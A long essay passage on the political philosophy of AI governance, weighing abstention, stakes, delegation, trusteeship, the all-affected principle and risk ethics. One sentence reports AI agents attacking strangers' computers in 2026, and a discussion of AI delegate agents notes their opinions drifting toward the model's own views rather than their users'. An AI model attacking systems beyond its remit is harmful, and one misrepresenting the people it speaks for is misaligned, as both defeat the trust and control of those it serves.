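The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Voting Ethics* that people have a moral duty to abstain unless they have good evidence that their choice will promote the common good. Nobody has to vote, he says, since there are many other ways to serve one's fellow citizens. He compares the electorate to a jury in a murder trial. Jurors who decide from ignorance or selfishness wrong the defendant, and such voters wrong everyone who has to live under the result.

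Since one vote almost never settles an election, Brennan has to explain why a single bad vote is wrong. He imagines a hundred-member firing squad about to shoot an innocent child, who will certainly die. It would still be wrong to fire a 101st shot. He concludes that people should not take part in collectively harmful activities when refraining takes little sacrifice, and calls this the Clean Hands Principle. The altruist's arithmetic about voting gives a simpler reason. If an informed vote can be worth $3 million to other people in expectation, a misinformed vote could do them a similar amount of harm.

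Brennan's standard also applies to the well informed. He counts voting for narrow self-interest as voting badly, so an engineer who backs a candidate to protect the value of their shares should stay at home too. Oddly, the Clean Hands Principle restricts the engineer's vote more than their work, because it forbids only what people can avoid without much sacrifice. Skipping an election is easy, while giving up a $400,000 salary is a large sacrifice.

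González-Ricoy (2012), in *Depoliticising the Polls*, objects that people disagree about what a bad vote is, and that they hold votes because they disagree. Brennan likens an ignorant voter to an untrained surgeon, but a surgeon's aim is mostly settled in advance, whereas voters choose aims as well as means. The objection is strong in the case of AI, because technical knowledge, such as how to train a model, doesn't settle how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for faster cures. González-Ricoy concedes that plain ignorance is easier to identify, and that people unaware of the most basic political facts may well have a duty to abstain.

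Brennan has a stronger case when he denies that everyone must vote. In *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote*, Brennan and Freiman (2025) point out that most arguments for such a duty name a worthy goal without showing why people must pursue it by voting. If they are right, abstainers have done nothing wrong and haven't forfeited their say.

But a duty to abstain would not give anyone else a right to decide. A drunk person should not drive, but that doesn't give the nearest sober person a right to take the car. Brennan's argument is about what abstainers owe other people, so a defender of the engaged minority also has to show why its members are entitled to bind those who abstain.

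### Whether those with most at stake take part

The political philosopher Ben Saunders defends low turnout without relying on expertise. In *The democratic turnout 'problem'* (2011), he argues that democracy requires only that citizens have the opportunity to exercise power, not that they use it. Abstention may even improve a decision. If people who hardly care about a new bypass stay at home, the villagers whose houses it would pass have more influence. In *Increasing Turnout* (2010), he thinks that pushing everyone to the polls could distort the result.

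The principle behind this comes from Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the available options differ in their effect on that person's interests. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they usually are in a national election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who hardly care overrule people who may lose a great deal.

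Abstention can produce roughly the right result without anyone measuring how much each voter has at stake. Suppose a 40% minority has much at stake and a 60% majority has little. The minority loses if everybody votes, but wins if more than a third of the majority stays home. Weighting votes by stakes would also have let the minority win.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not give experts extra votes. Technical knowledge helps people judge whether a policy will achieve its aim, but they can have it without knowing other people's interests or wanting to serve them. Experts may properly have more influence by giving good reasons, because the people they persuade then act on their own judgment. Extra votes for experts may be acceptable where everyone has the same interests and differs only in knowledge, as in the original version of the worked example.

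This defense of the engaged minority requires showing that its members have much more at stake in AI than everyone else. They often have much more money at stake. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by human flourishing, and everyone's life is at stake in a decision that affects the risk of catastrophe.

Even if we count every dollar as a stake, the companies have more power than their stakes warrant. Take again a decision that would change everyone's risk of death by one percentage point, which gives each person $100,000 at stake. Suppose each of the 26,259 people whom Trask counted at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also stands to gain or lose $5 million in pay and shares. Those employees have about $134 billion at stake, and the world's eight billion people have $800 trillion. Power in proportion to stakes would give the employees about 0.02% of the total. If the change in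 risk were a thousand times smaller, their share would rise to about 14%, which is still far less than the power they have now.

The argument works better for smaller decisions. Whether Claude answers in paragraphs or bullet points matters mainly to the people who use it, so nobody else has much reason to get involved. The argument would also support giving extra influence to some people outside the companies, such as translators who may lose their livelihoods or families living beside a planned data centre. But having more at stake doesn't in itself give them a seat on a company's board or a place among the reviewers of its model's constitution.

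Turnout isn't a very good guide to stakes in ordinary politics either. Feddersen and Pesendorfer cite an estimate by the political scientists Raymond Wolfinger and Steven Rosenstone that four more years of schooling make an American between 4 and 13 percentage points more likely to vote, at the same income. A graduate doesn't have more at stake in whether AI kills everyone than someone who left school at sixteen. Saunders accepts that turnout tracks stakes imperfectly and that unequal turnout is bad when it worsens existing disadvantages, though he blames the disadvantages rather than the abstention.

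Saunders (2025), in *Voting, Representation, and Institutions*, also argues that people who do not vote still have some protection, because politicians cannot safely ignore people whom a rival could mobilise next time. This protection disappears once decision-makers can count on people staying out. American legislators can be certain that a Kenyan will never vote against them, and an AI company can be nearly as certain that people who have never paid for its products will not cancel a subscription.

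### When abstaining is delegating

Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe uninformed voters as delegating their vote by abstaining. This is fair in a model where all the informed voters agree and want the right answer. Outside that model, delegating means letting someone else decide on terms you can set and withdraw. A shareholder who cannot attend a meeting can name a proxy, tell the proxy how to vote, and usually cancel the arrangement before the vote. Someone who has never heard of Claude's constitution didn't choose who wrote it or set any terms, and has no arrangement to cancel. Even people who deliberately leave AI to the experts haven't said which experts they mean, and Amodei and Sacks would make different decisions for them.

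In a liquid democracy, every member of a group can vote directly or pass their vote to another member, who may pass it on again. Members can usually choose different delegates for different subjects and take their votes back at any time. On AI, one person might choose a safety researcher, another might choose a union official, and a third might vote directly. The first two would know whom they had chosen and could drop a delegate who took a job they disliked.

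The main worry is that too many votes end up with too few people. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, by Christoph Kling and colleagues (2015), studied the German Pirate Party, which ran a large online system for delegating votes. A few "super-voters" collected enough delegations to have great power on paper, but they usually voted with the majority and did not use all of it. This is encouraging, though a small party whose members chose to join is a favorable setting for delegation. Concentration can do harm even when delegates are honest. *Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks* (2016) analyzes a case where experts truthfully recommend how to vote and uninformed people follow them. If one expert has a larger audience than the others, that expert's honest mistakes can carry too much weight, and the group may do worse than if nobody had given advice.

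Liquid democracy also requires people to choose and monitor a delegate, which takes some of the time they were trying to save. An AI agent could do more of this work. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions by itself, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, can propose a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks the proposed statements. Users can change any of this later, and a weekly email shows them something their agent has done that may misrepresent them.

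In principle, this is much closer to delegation than abstaining is. The user has a particular delegate, can tell it what to think, and can withdraw what it wrote. In practice, the agents weren't very good at representing particular people. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. But in one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", and agents with longer notes were no more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's view of a topic was replacing the user's.

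The website's own agents run on a model made by Google, so anyone who sent one to discuss how to govern AI would have a delegate built by one of the companies under discussion. There is no evidence that this tilts the agents' opinions, and agents that users brought from elsewhere, presumably running on a wider range of models, were just as alike. Still, sending one of the website's agents would be a strange choice for anyone worried about *q*.

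Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, and others may never have looked, so their silence is as hard to interpret as any other. Correcting an agent's notes affects only what it writes afterwards. Users who discover that their agent has misunderstood them have to find and fix its earlier opinions one at a time, which takes longer the more it has written.

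Most people don't seem to want a delegate of this kind. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which studies how the public could help govern AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to handle its decisions. Of these, 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, and 8.4% chose a human who does so. Another 49.7% wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues while they make the decision themselves. Only 9.5% would be comfortable sending an AI to a meeting in their place, though 26.6% would let one represent their arguments.

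The respondents came from an online panel, two thirds of them were under 35, and the questions concerned community decisions rather than frontier AI. People who sign up to answer surveys are probably keener than most to have their say. But the result still weakens the case for treating abstention as delegation, because so few people picked a human delegate when CIP offered them one.

A defender could reply that actions are better evidence than surveys, and that nearly a million people in Illinois left the amendment blank when they could have voted on it. Some of them were probably deferring to people who knew more. Others may have thought their vote would make no difference. In CIP's survey, 48.7% of respondents said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part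 if an AI sent them a personal report on how a decision would affect their household.

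## The view that trustees may decide for others

A trustee uses their own judgment to make decisions for other people's benefit, without taking instructions from them. A lawyer managing an inheritance for two small children doesn't ask them which bonds to buy or treat their silence as agreement. Because a trustee's authority doesn't depend on the beneficiaries' agreement, someone can defend the engaged minority as trustees while accepting that abstainers' silence isn't evidence of consent and that they haven't delegated the decision. OpenAI used the language of trusteeship in its 2018 charter, where it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must legally put another person's interests ahead of their own.

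### Burke and the voters of Bristol

In November 1774 the voters of Bristol elected two members of Parliament. Henry Cruger told them that their instructions should bind him, but Edmund Burke rejected this in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He said that a representative owes voters "not his industry only, but his judgement", and betrays them if he gives up that judgement to please them. He argued that governing depends on weighing arguments, and that voters who issue binding orders decide before the debate has begun, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who hear it. He also held that Parliament serves the whole nation, so a member for Bristol should not pursue Bristol's interests at everyone else's expense.

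A delegate does what their constituents want. Burke's trustee may go against constituents' wishes, but must stay in close touch with them, give their wishes great weight, and always put their interests before his own. A chief executive who owns a large block of shares would find that standard hard to meet.

As MP for Bristol, Burke acted against his constituents' wishes on several issues, and by 1780 he had annoyed so many that he withdrew from the election. He may well have been right on those issues, but voters could drop him without first proving him wrong. He then took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, and stayed in Parliament until 1794, so the people of Bristol still lived under laws he voted on.

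Good intentions don't make someone a trustee. Suppose a neighbour hears that the children's lawyer has gone abroad, takes over the inheritance, and invests it wisely for the children's benefit. Nobody appointed the neighbour. English lawyers call such a person a *trustee de son tort*, a trustee through their own wrongdoing. A court will hold the neighbour to a trustee's duties, including making good any losses from a breach, but this doesn't give the neighbour a right to the role. An AI company that takes charge of humanity's interests uninvited may likewise have a trustee's duties without a right to the role.

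In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin looked for what was right on both sides of the quarrel between Burke and Cruger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats the book as the common starting point for the subject. Pitkin argues that representing people means acting in their interest and in a way that responds to them. Someone who is bad with numbers might send a representative to a financial conference. The representative should remember what that person wanted from the conference, but shouldn't imitate them by panicking at the figures and choosing badly. Pitkin lets a representative go against people's wishes occasionally, but not in a serious and lasting way.

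On this account, the people represented must also be able to act and judge for themselves. A babysitter, for example, can look after a baby without representing it. Similarly, a laboratory head who thinks the public is too ignorant for its wishes to count might do the public a great deal of good, but would be acting as its guardian rather than its representative.

### Speaking for people who never chose you

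Legislators sometimes represent people outside their own districts. Barney Frank represented a Massachusetts district but also spoke in Congress for gay people across the country. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this surrogate representation. People in other districts can't vote the legislator out, so it fails the usual test of accountability, and Mansbridge judges the whole system instead of each relationship in it. Her test, quoted by Pârvu (2010) in *The Avatars of Virtual Representation*, is whether each conflicting interest has its proportional share of advocates in the legislature and each important perspective gets an adequate hearing. Mansbridge (2011), in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, extended the system to include unelected representatives outside the legislature.

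By this test, a safety researcher who talks only about extinction isn't failing translators who fear for their jobs, as long as somebody else speaks for them about as forcefully. That condition is hard to meet. When six companies signed the White House accord in September, nobody signed for translators, hospital patients or the rest of the world.

Burke saw a limit to representation without election. In a 1792 letter about Irish Catholics, which Pârvu discusses, he allowed that people could have trustees "not actually chosen by them" if the trustees shared their interests and feelings. Birmingham could rely on Bristol's members of Parliament because the two places had the same interests. But he thought this could not last without some basis in real elections. Irish Catholics had no vote and were ruled by an opposing group. A software engineer in San Francisco and a bus driver in Lagos both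 want to survive, so the engineer's judgment about extinction may serve them both fairly well, but they are much less likely to agree about who should get the profits from AI.

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, starts from claims to represent people rather than from elections. Someone making such a claim portrays a group of people in a particular way and tells an audience that a certain person or organisation stands for them. One of Saward's examples is the claim, made to Western politicians, that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of indebted countries. The people in those countries need not hear it. Claims about AI and humanity often work in the same way. A campaigner for a halt may describe humanity as frightened of being replaced, while an enthusiast describes patients waiting for cures, and both usually address governments, journalists and donors.

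People who are spoken for can always reply, in Saward's words, "who are you to tell me what I want?" In 2005 Michael Howard, the Conservative leader, presented the British as deeply concerned about immigration, but the election result largely didn't support that portrayal. No election tests a company's portrayal of humanity. Saward also warns that speaking for people can silence them, and that an elite with privileged access to the means of making such claims can use those claims as a weapon. His theory explains how people come to speak for others but doesn't settle when they have a right to.

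In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin describes "informal political representatives", such as Greta Thunberg or a neighbour at a council meeting, who speak for a group without any organised election or selection. They become representatives because an audience treats them as such. When a senator asks a safety researcher what the public should fear, the researcher gains influence, but the public has authorised neither the question nor the answer. In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin nevertheless calls such representation a possible lifeline for oppressed groups, who may otherwise have no say.

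This defence suits campaigners much better than heads of AI laboratories, because legislators can ignore a campaigner who misjudges what humanity wants, while a laboratory head who makes the same mistake may act on it immediately by releasing a model. Most safety researchers only give advice, but those who run tests that can delay a release have some of the laboratory head's power, and they need more than an invitation to justify it.

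### The case for experts

Some questions about AI are too technical for a public vote to help much. To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a company needs virologists, test designers, and access to the model before its release. Other decisions are too urgent for a vote. If a company's agents start attacking strangers' computers, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, somebody has to shut them down long before a legislature could meet.

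Voters may also fail to reward prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Preventing an AI disaster has the same problem, because if it works, voters see what it cost but not the damage it prevented.

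Company leaders don't necessarily look further ahead. Suppose that releasing a model now has a 0.1% chance of doing $20 trillion of damage, and that six months of extra testing would remove the danger but cost the company $5 billion in profit. The expected damage is

0.1% × $20 trillion = $20 billion,

so the company ought to wait. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and a purely self-interested board would release the model. Expertise would help the board to estimate the 0.1%, but it wouldn't give the board a reason to care about the other $19 billion.

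Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give decisions to people whom voters can't remove. Much of his case is that politicians find some promises hard to keep. They may sincerely want low inflation, but cutting interest rates is tempting just before an election, so legislators give the decision to a central bank. A government could also sincerely promise to stop any dangerous AI model, then discover that the model is worth a lot of money and that China has one nearly as good. An independent body might keep the promise. I think this is the strongest argument for expert trustees in AI, and it counts against giving the job to the companies, which would be most tempted to break the promise.

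### Tucker's conditions and the lessons of administrative law

Tucker attaches strict conditions. Elected legislators must give the body a clear aim, so that outsiders can see whether it is succeeding, and limit its powers. They must also oversee it and decide in advance what happens in an emergency. The body must be open about how it makes decisions. Tucker would leave major choices about values, or about who gains and who loses, to elected politicians.

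The Bank of England has a clear aim. The government sets its inflation target at 2%, and if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write an open letter explaining why. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether an aim like "benefit humanity" has been met. Legislators could set a narrower aim, for instance that no company may release a model that makes it much easier for an amateur to produce a dangerous virus, and let experts design the tests and decide which models fail. On Tucker's terms, legislators could not let experts set the pace of AI development, because the pace affects whose jobs disappear and how much risk everyone runs. Much of what goes into an AI model's constitution is also a choice of values.

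*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws similar lessons from American administrative law, the rules that govern federal agencies. The paper is about handing AI governance to AI systems, but the rules were developed for human experts who know more than their overseers and may drift from their original purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency must let people comment on a proposed rule and give its true reasons for a decision, not a justification it thought of later. A judge who doesn't know whether a chemical limit is correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence.

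Caputo suggests that an AI system could work out when a model needs a full safety evaluation, while an accountable human might still accept or reject the proposal. It would make sense to divide the work the same way between a company's experts, who would do the technical work, and a public official, who would make the final decision. Most AI companies today do both. They also write their own mandates and decide what those mandates mean. American agencies don't have that freedom, and in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring even to their interpretations of the laws that set them up.

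### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* contains the best-known objection to rule by experts. Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people are better at finding the right ones. But he denies that this entitles those people to rule, because knowing the right answer doesn't give anyone authority over others. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient ought to take a pill still has no right to force the patient to swallow it.

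Estlund thinks that authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that any list of experts will meet reasonable objections. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity and LeCun has called such fears preposterous. Both understand neural networks, so an outsider who wants to defer to the experts has to choose between them on some other basis. Estlund adds that a well-educated group may share a bias that nobody has identified. One possible source of bias among frontier AI developers is that people who think nobody should build the technology rarely apply to work on it.

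Abiri (2026) makes a parallel argument about perceived legitimacy in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. Meta created an Oversight Board that works somewhat like a court and publishes reasons for its decisions about what people may post. Abiri thinks such procedures can help justify how Meta moderates speech, but not how much power Meta has over it. Abiri says much the same about the constitutions companies write for their AI models.

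The trustee can reply that somebody has to decide. If Anthropic had refused to choose any values for Claude, Claude would still have picked some up from its training text. Waiting for the world's permission is also a choice, and it favours rivals who don't wait. On this view, the people in charge should act, explain themselves, and let everyone else judge the results.

Mansbridge's work gives this reply some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge distinguishes accountability through punishment from accountability through explanation, and thinks that accountability can rest mostly on explanation when a representative already shares people's aims. But the public did not select the heads of the AI companies, whereas this model begins with people selecting a representative whose aims they share and keeps some threat of punishment as a backup.

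Necessity gives people a limited right to act. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel and steer to the side of the road, but may not drive on to a town of their choosing or keep the wheel when a relief driver arrives. Necessity is also a weaker excuse for anyone who helped to cause the emergency. AI companies have to choose some values for their models, but nobody made them build the models. They can answer that a worse company would have built such models instead, which may be true, but each of their rivals can give the same answer.

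Accountability after a decision is useful only if people can still act on it. Customers and investors can punish an AI company, and courts can if it breaks the law, but most people affected are neither customers nor investors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit give some power to people with a public purpose, but the companies set these up themselves.

Someone who decides about AI on other people's behalf is a trustee, and not a self-appointed ruler, to the extent that:

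- a body entitled to act for the people affected, such as an elected legislature, gave them the job and stated its purpose;
- the job has limits that they can't change, and leaves major choices about values and about winners and losers to others;
- they don't stand to profit from deciding one way;
- they hear objections before they decide, and publish their real reasons;
- someone independent can overrule or dismiss them while it would still make a difference.

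## The view that the people affected must authorise the decision

If a body entitled to act for the people affected must appoint the trustees, someone has to work out who those people are. The broadest answer is the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. People who hold this view don't accept good judgment or good intentions as a substitute.

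### Everyone whom a decision affects

The emperor Justinian's law code contains an early version of this view, that everyone must approve what affects everyone alike. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, associate the modern version with the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government.

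Their example comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a Texas billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from a giant gun. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if Americans expected to gain and fully supported the billionaire, the people facing the storms would have no say, and the all-affected principle explains why they could complain. A laboratory that built superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at essentially every mental task) would be in a similar position to the billionaire.

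Dahl thought nobody was likely to find a better general principle of inclusion than this one, but he noticed that it had odd results. One city might need different electorates for schools and for zoning. He also saw some wisdom in the half-serious remark of a Latin American friend, who said his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to his country.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin identifies a deeper problem with this view. We can't tell whom a decision affects until we know what is decided, and that depends on who votes and which options they consider. Few Kenyans have much at stake if American legislators debate only the wording of a warning label on chatbots, but every Kenyan does if the legislators also consider halting the training of new models. Whoever sets the agenda would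 therefore also choose the electorate. Goodin's solution is to give a vote to everyone who might well feel the effects of "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda", which would let nearly everyone in the world vote on nearly everything.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts this conclusion. He thinks there would ideally be one global democracy, although sovereign states, language barriers and people's limited sympathy for strangers may make it impossible or even undesirable for now. He isn't worried about including people a decision doesn't affect, because he expects them to vote at random and make no difference to the outcome.

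Unaffected voters would make a difference to small decisions. Suppose 1,000 villagers vote 600 to 400 for a new well, and six billion other adults each vote by tossing a coin. The random votes will typically favour one side by tens of thousands (the standard deviation of the margin is √6,000,000,000, or about 77,000), so the villagers' majority wins only about 50.1% of the time. Goodin's global electorate works if unaffected people stay at home, or if the decision affects almost everyone, as a decision to build superintelligence would.

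### Everyone who has to obey

A narrower principle gives a say only to people who are subject to a rule. Fung and Gray trace the reasoning to Locke and Rousseau. Governments can force people to obey, and political rights help make that force legitimate. On this principle, Kenyans have no claim to vote on American AI law as long as it doesn't bind them. They have no claim against an American laboratory either, because the laboratory doesn't command anyone by training a model.

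This principle explains ordinary elections fairly well, though tourists must obey a country's traffic laws without voting on them. It is much less convincing for AI, because a company can put people out of work or in danger without giving them orders. The billionaire in Stephenson's novel also affects people without commanding them.

The all-affected principle faces stronger objections than this. According to Fung and Gray, the political theorist Anna Stilz warns that a vote may not protect the people who most need protection, since a minority such as the Navajo can be outvoted. She also worries that a community with its own priorities could lose control of its affairs if everyone it affected had a vote. This second worry would be a good reason to keep foreigners out of a decision about chatbots in Kenyan schools, but a community's right to run its own affairs does not include a right to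 endanger everyone else.

Laura Valentini, another contributor to Fung and Gray's book, was living in Britain without citizenship at the time of the Brexit referendum. She thinks she should have had some influence because she contributed to the country's shared institutions, not merely because the result affected her. By the same reasoning, people whose writing trained AI models might have a claim to influence decisions about AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) cites research describing people who generate data as "co-designers" of AI systems. But most of them never knowingly joined a shared project. Basing claims on contribution would also give a prolific blogger in London a stronger claim than a bus driver in Lagos who has just as much to lose.

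### Being at someone's mercy

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) revived an older idea of freedom. In a standard example, a slave has a kind master who never gives an unwelcome order. Nobody interferes with the slave, but the slave still isn't free, because the lack of interference depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence, so you are free when nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life, whether or not they would use it.

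If Pettit is right, the head of an AI company can't justify unchecked power by using it well. Even if the company released only safe models and shared the profits generously, the public would still depend on its goodwill. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this if the company can ignore the answer. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites Pettit's later condition that citizens must have "equally shared control" over those in power.

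One objection is that every motorist has the power to run over a pedestrian. A republican can reply that courts and police check that power, so pedestrians don't live at motorists' mercy. AI companies face some checks too, including lawsuits and the laws of the places where they operate. The complaint about domination applies to whatever power those checks leave uncontrolled, so it weakens as regulation improves.

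Rost applies Pettit's standard to a superintelligence given limited powers to govern. Even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate people who couldn't effectively challenge it, and Rost doubts that better institutions could solve this if the machine were permanently far more capable than those institutions. This suggests a limit on what voters can authorise. Goodin recalls John Stuart Mill's argument that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because respect for people's choices gives no reason to respect a choice to give up all future choice. By the same reasoning, a majority could not legitimately install a ruler that later majorities could not remove.

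### The argument from risk

A simpler argument is that anyone who builds superintelligence exposes everybody to a danger of death, and nobody may do that to other people without their agreement. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company. Torres thinks AI companies get away with saying much worse, and calls it tyranny to build such a technology without people's consent.

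Some AI researchers use similar language. Fortune (2026) reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Russell's complaint that governments have neglected their duty to protect people doesn't by itself imply that everyone must have a vote. Torres also quotes Sam Altman, who told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. Otherwise, Altman said, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held the elections.

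The argument depends on the danger being real. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts think there is around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. Others think the danger is negligible, but a company can't settle that disagreement for everyone else just by adopting the more comfortable view.

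### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Rost put the number of signatories at more than 133,000. If scientists agreed that a design was safe but the public still didn't want it, the ban would stay in place.

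Under the Statement, companies would have to stop unless the public actively approved, which reverses consent by default. But the Statement makes public buy-in a condition only for lifting the ban and doesn't mention it as a condition for imposing one, and its signers amount to about one in every 60,000 people. The signers can point to polling that shows 64% agreement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. They can also reply that a ban doesn't expose anyone to a new danger, though people who need a cure that superintelligence might find could disagree.

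The signers don't define strong public buy-in. At least four readings are possible:

| Reading | What would lift the ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Large majorities say yes in repeated surveys across many countries | People may think about the question for a minute, and nobody has to honour the answer |
| Referendums | Voters say yes in each country that wants to build | People elsewhere share the danger without a vote |
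| Legislation | Elected lawmakers permit it | Elections turn mostly on other issues |
| Treaty | Most governments agree, including those without an AI laboratory | Many governments don't answer to their own people |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a treaty that could put the ban into practice, potentially for decades. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and could open some paths to authoritarian rule. But if governments alone decided when to end such a treaty, public buy-in would mean little in countries without free elections.

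The word "strong" suggests more than a bare majority. Goodin notes that democracies have good reason to require supermajorities for big decisions such as amending a constitution, and few decisions are bigger than this one. But even if two thirds of the world approved, more than 2.5 billion people would not have agreed. The Statement's standard is therefore much weaker than the individual consent a surgeon needs.

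### Being asked and being in control

AI companies already ask the public for advice. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal welcome this but insist that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company that invites advice has already set the agenda and chosen where advice is welcome. When the public interest conflicts with the interests of people who have invested tens of billions of dollars, they expect the investors to prevail. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental task at least as well as a typical person. They think the public should decide whether to build AGI at all, and not only what precautions companies should take.

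One way to tell input from control is to ask whether people could have stopped the decision by saying no. The thousand or so Americans who helped draw up principles for an Anthropic model could influence what it said, but they couldn't stop the company from training it. The same is true of the Claude users whom Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* describes a scale of democratic involvement from minimal consultation to substantive collective control, and both exercises belong near the consultation end.

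*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which is the source of that scale, suggests some questions that might deserve real public control, including whether AI agents can be legal persons, whether they can replace human workers, and what limits to put on relationships between people and AI. Regulators could decide all of these in the ordinary way, under laws passed by a legislature.

Lazar and Pascal are too quick to call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for private companies to pursue AGI unilaterally, since private inventors have pursued most technologies that way, including some that changed everyone's life. Their example of human cloning is more persuasive. It shows that societies can choose to slow or stop a technology, as they did with cloning, without a worldwide vote. Lazar and Pascal also want governments to fund a public alternative to the private laboratories. That would give a country's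 citizens control over one laboratory, but the private ones would continue as before and foreigners would have no more say than they do now.

Lazar and Pascal have another reason to want a decision before AGI exists. They predict that once a machine governs better than people do, schools, workplaces and government agencies will be tempted to hand over tasks to it, and eventually to let it set their priorities. People might keep a formal right to overrule it and never use that right. Institutions might resist this more than they expect, but if they are right, the public will find it easiest to refuse these systems before they are in use.

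### Why anyone may drive a car

If nobody may expose other people to danger without their agreement, each person has a veto over almost everything. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that you could forbid me to drive in your town, I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Ordinary morality allows some risks. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example that most people find it unacceptable to drive in a way that has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian, but accept a 1 in 1 billion chance.

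Hansson rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms. He imagines a gas leak at a factory. Sending in the only qualified repairman has a 90% chance of killing him. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10, but a rational manager might still refuse to do it because it would be unfair to him.

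Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to danger by others and asks what can override it. A benefit to the person exposed might, but that condition alone would forbid most driving, since other people's journeys don't benefit me. But drivers can exchange risks. I let you endanger me slightly because you let me do the same to you. People can also exchange different risks, as when I live near a factory that makes your medicine and you live near one that makes mine. Hansson adds a condition of fairness, because a system could give a lower class all the dangerous jobs and still leave them slightly better off than they would be outside society. He concludes that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

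Frontier AI might meet part of this test. Take a bus driver in Lagos who can expect to live another 30 years. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing the driver soon and otherwise adds *x* years to their life. The driver breaks even when

0.9 × (30 + *x*) = 30,

which makes *x* about 3.3 years. If the risk is 1%, less than four months is enough. Cures for cancer and heart disease might well provide more than that, so a self-interested person could reasonably accept the gamble. The sum treats the death of everyone at once as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and it leaves out future people.

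The fairness condition is harder to meet. If slower development could deliver most of the same cures at a tenth of the risk, the driver could reasonably ask why they should bear the added risk of faster development when most of the extra profit would go to shareholders in richer countries. Comparing fast development with no AI at all doesn't answer that question, just as comparing a dangerous job with life outside society doesn't show that the job is fair.

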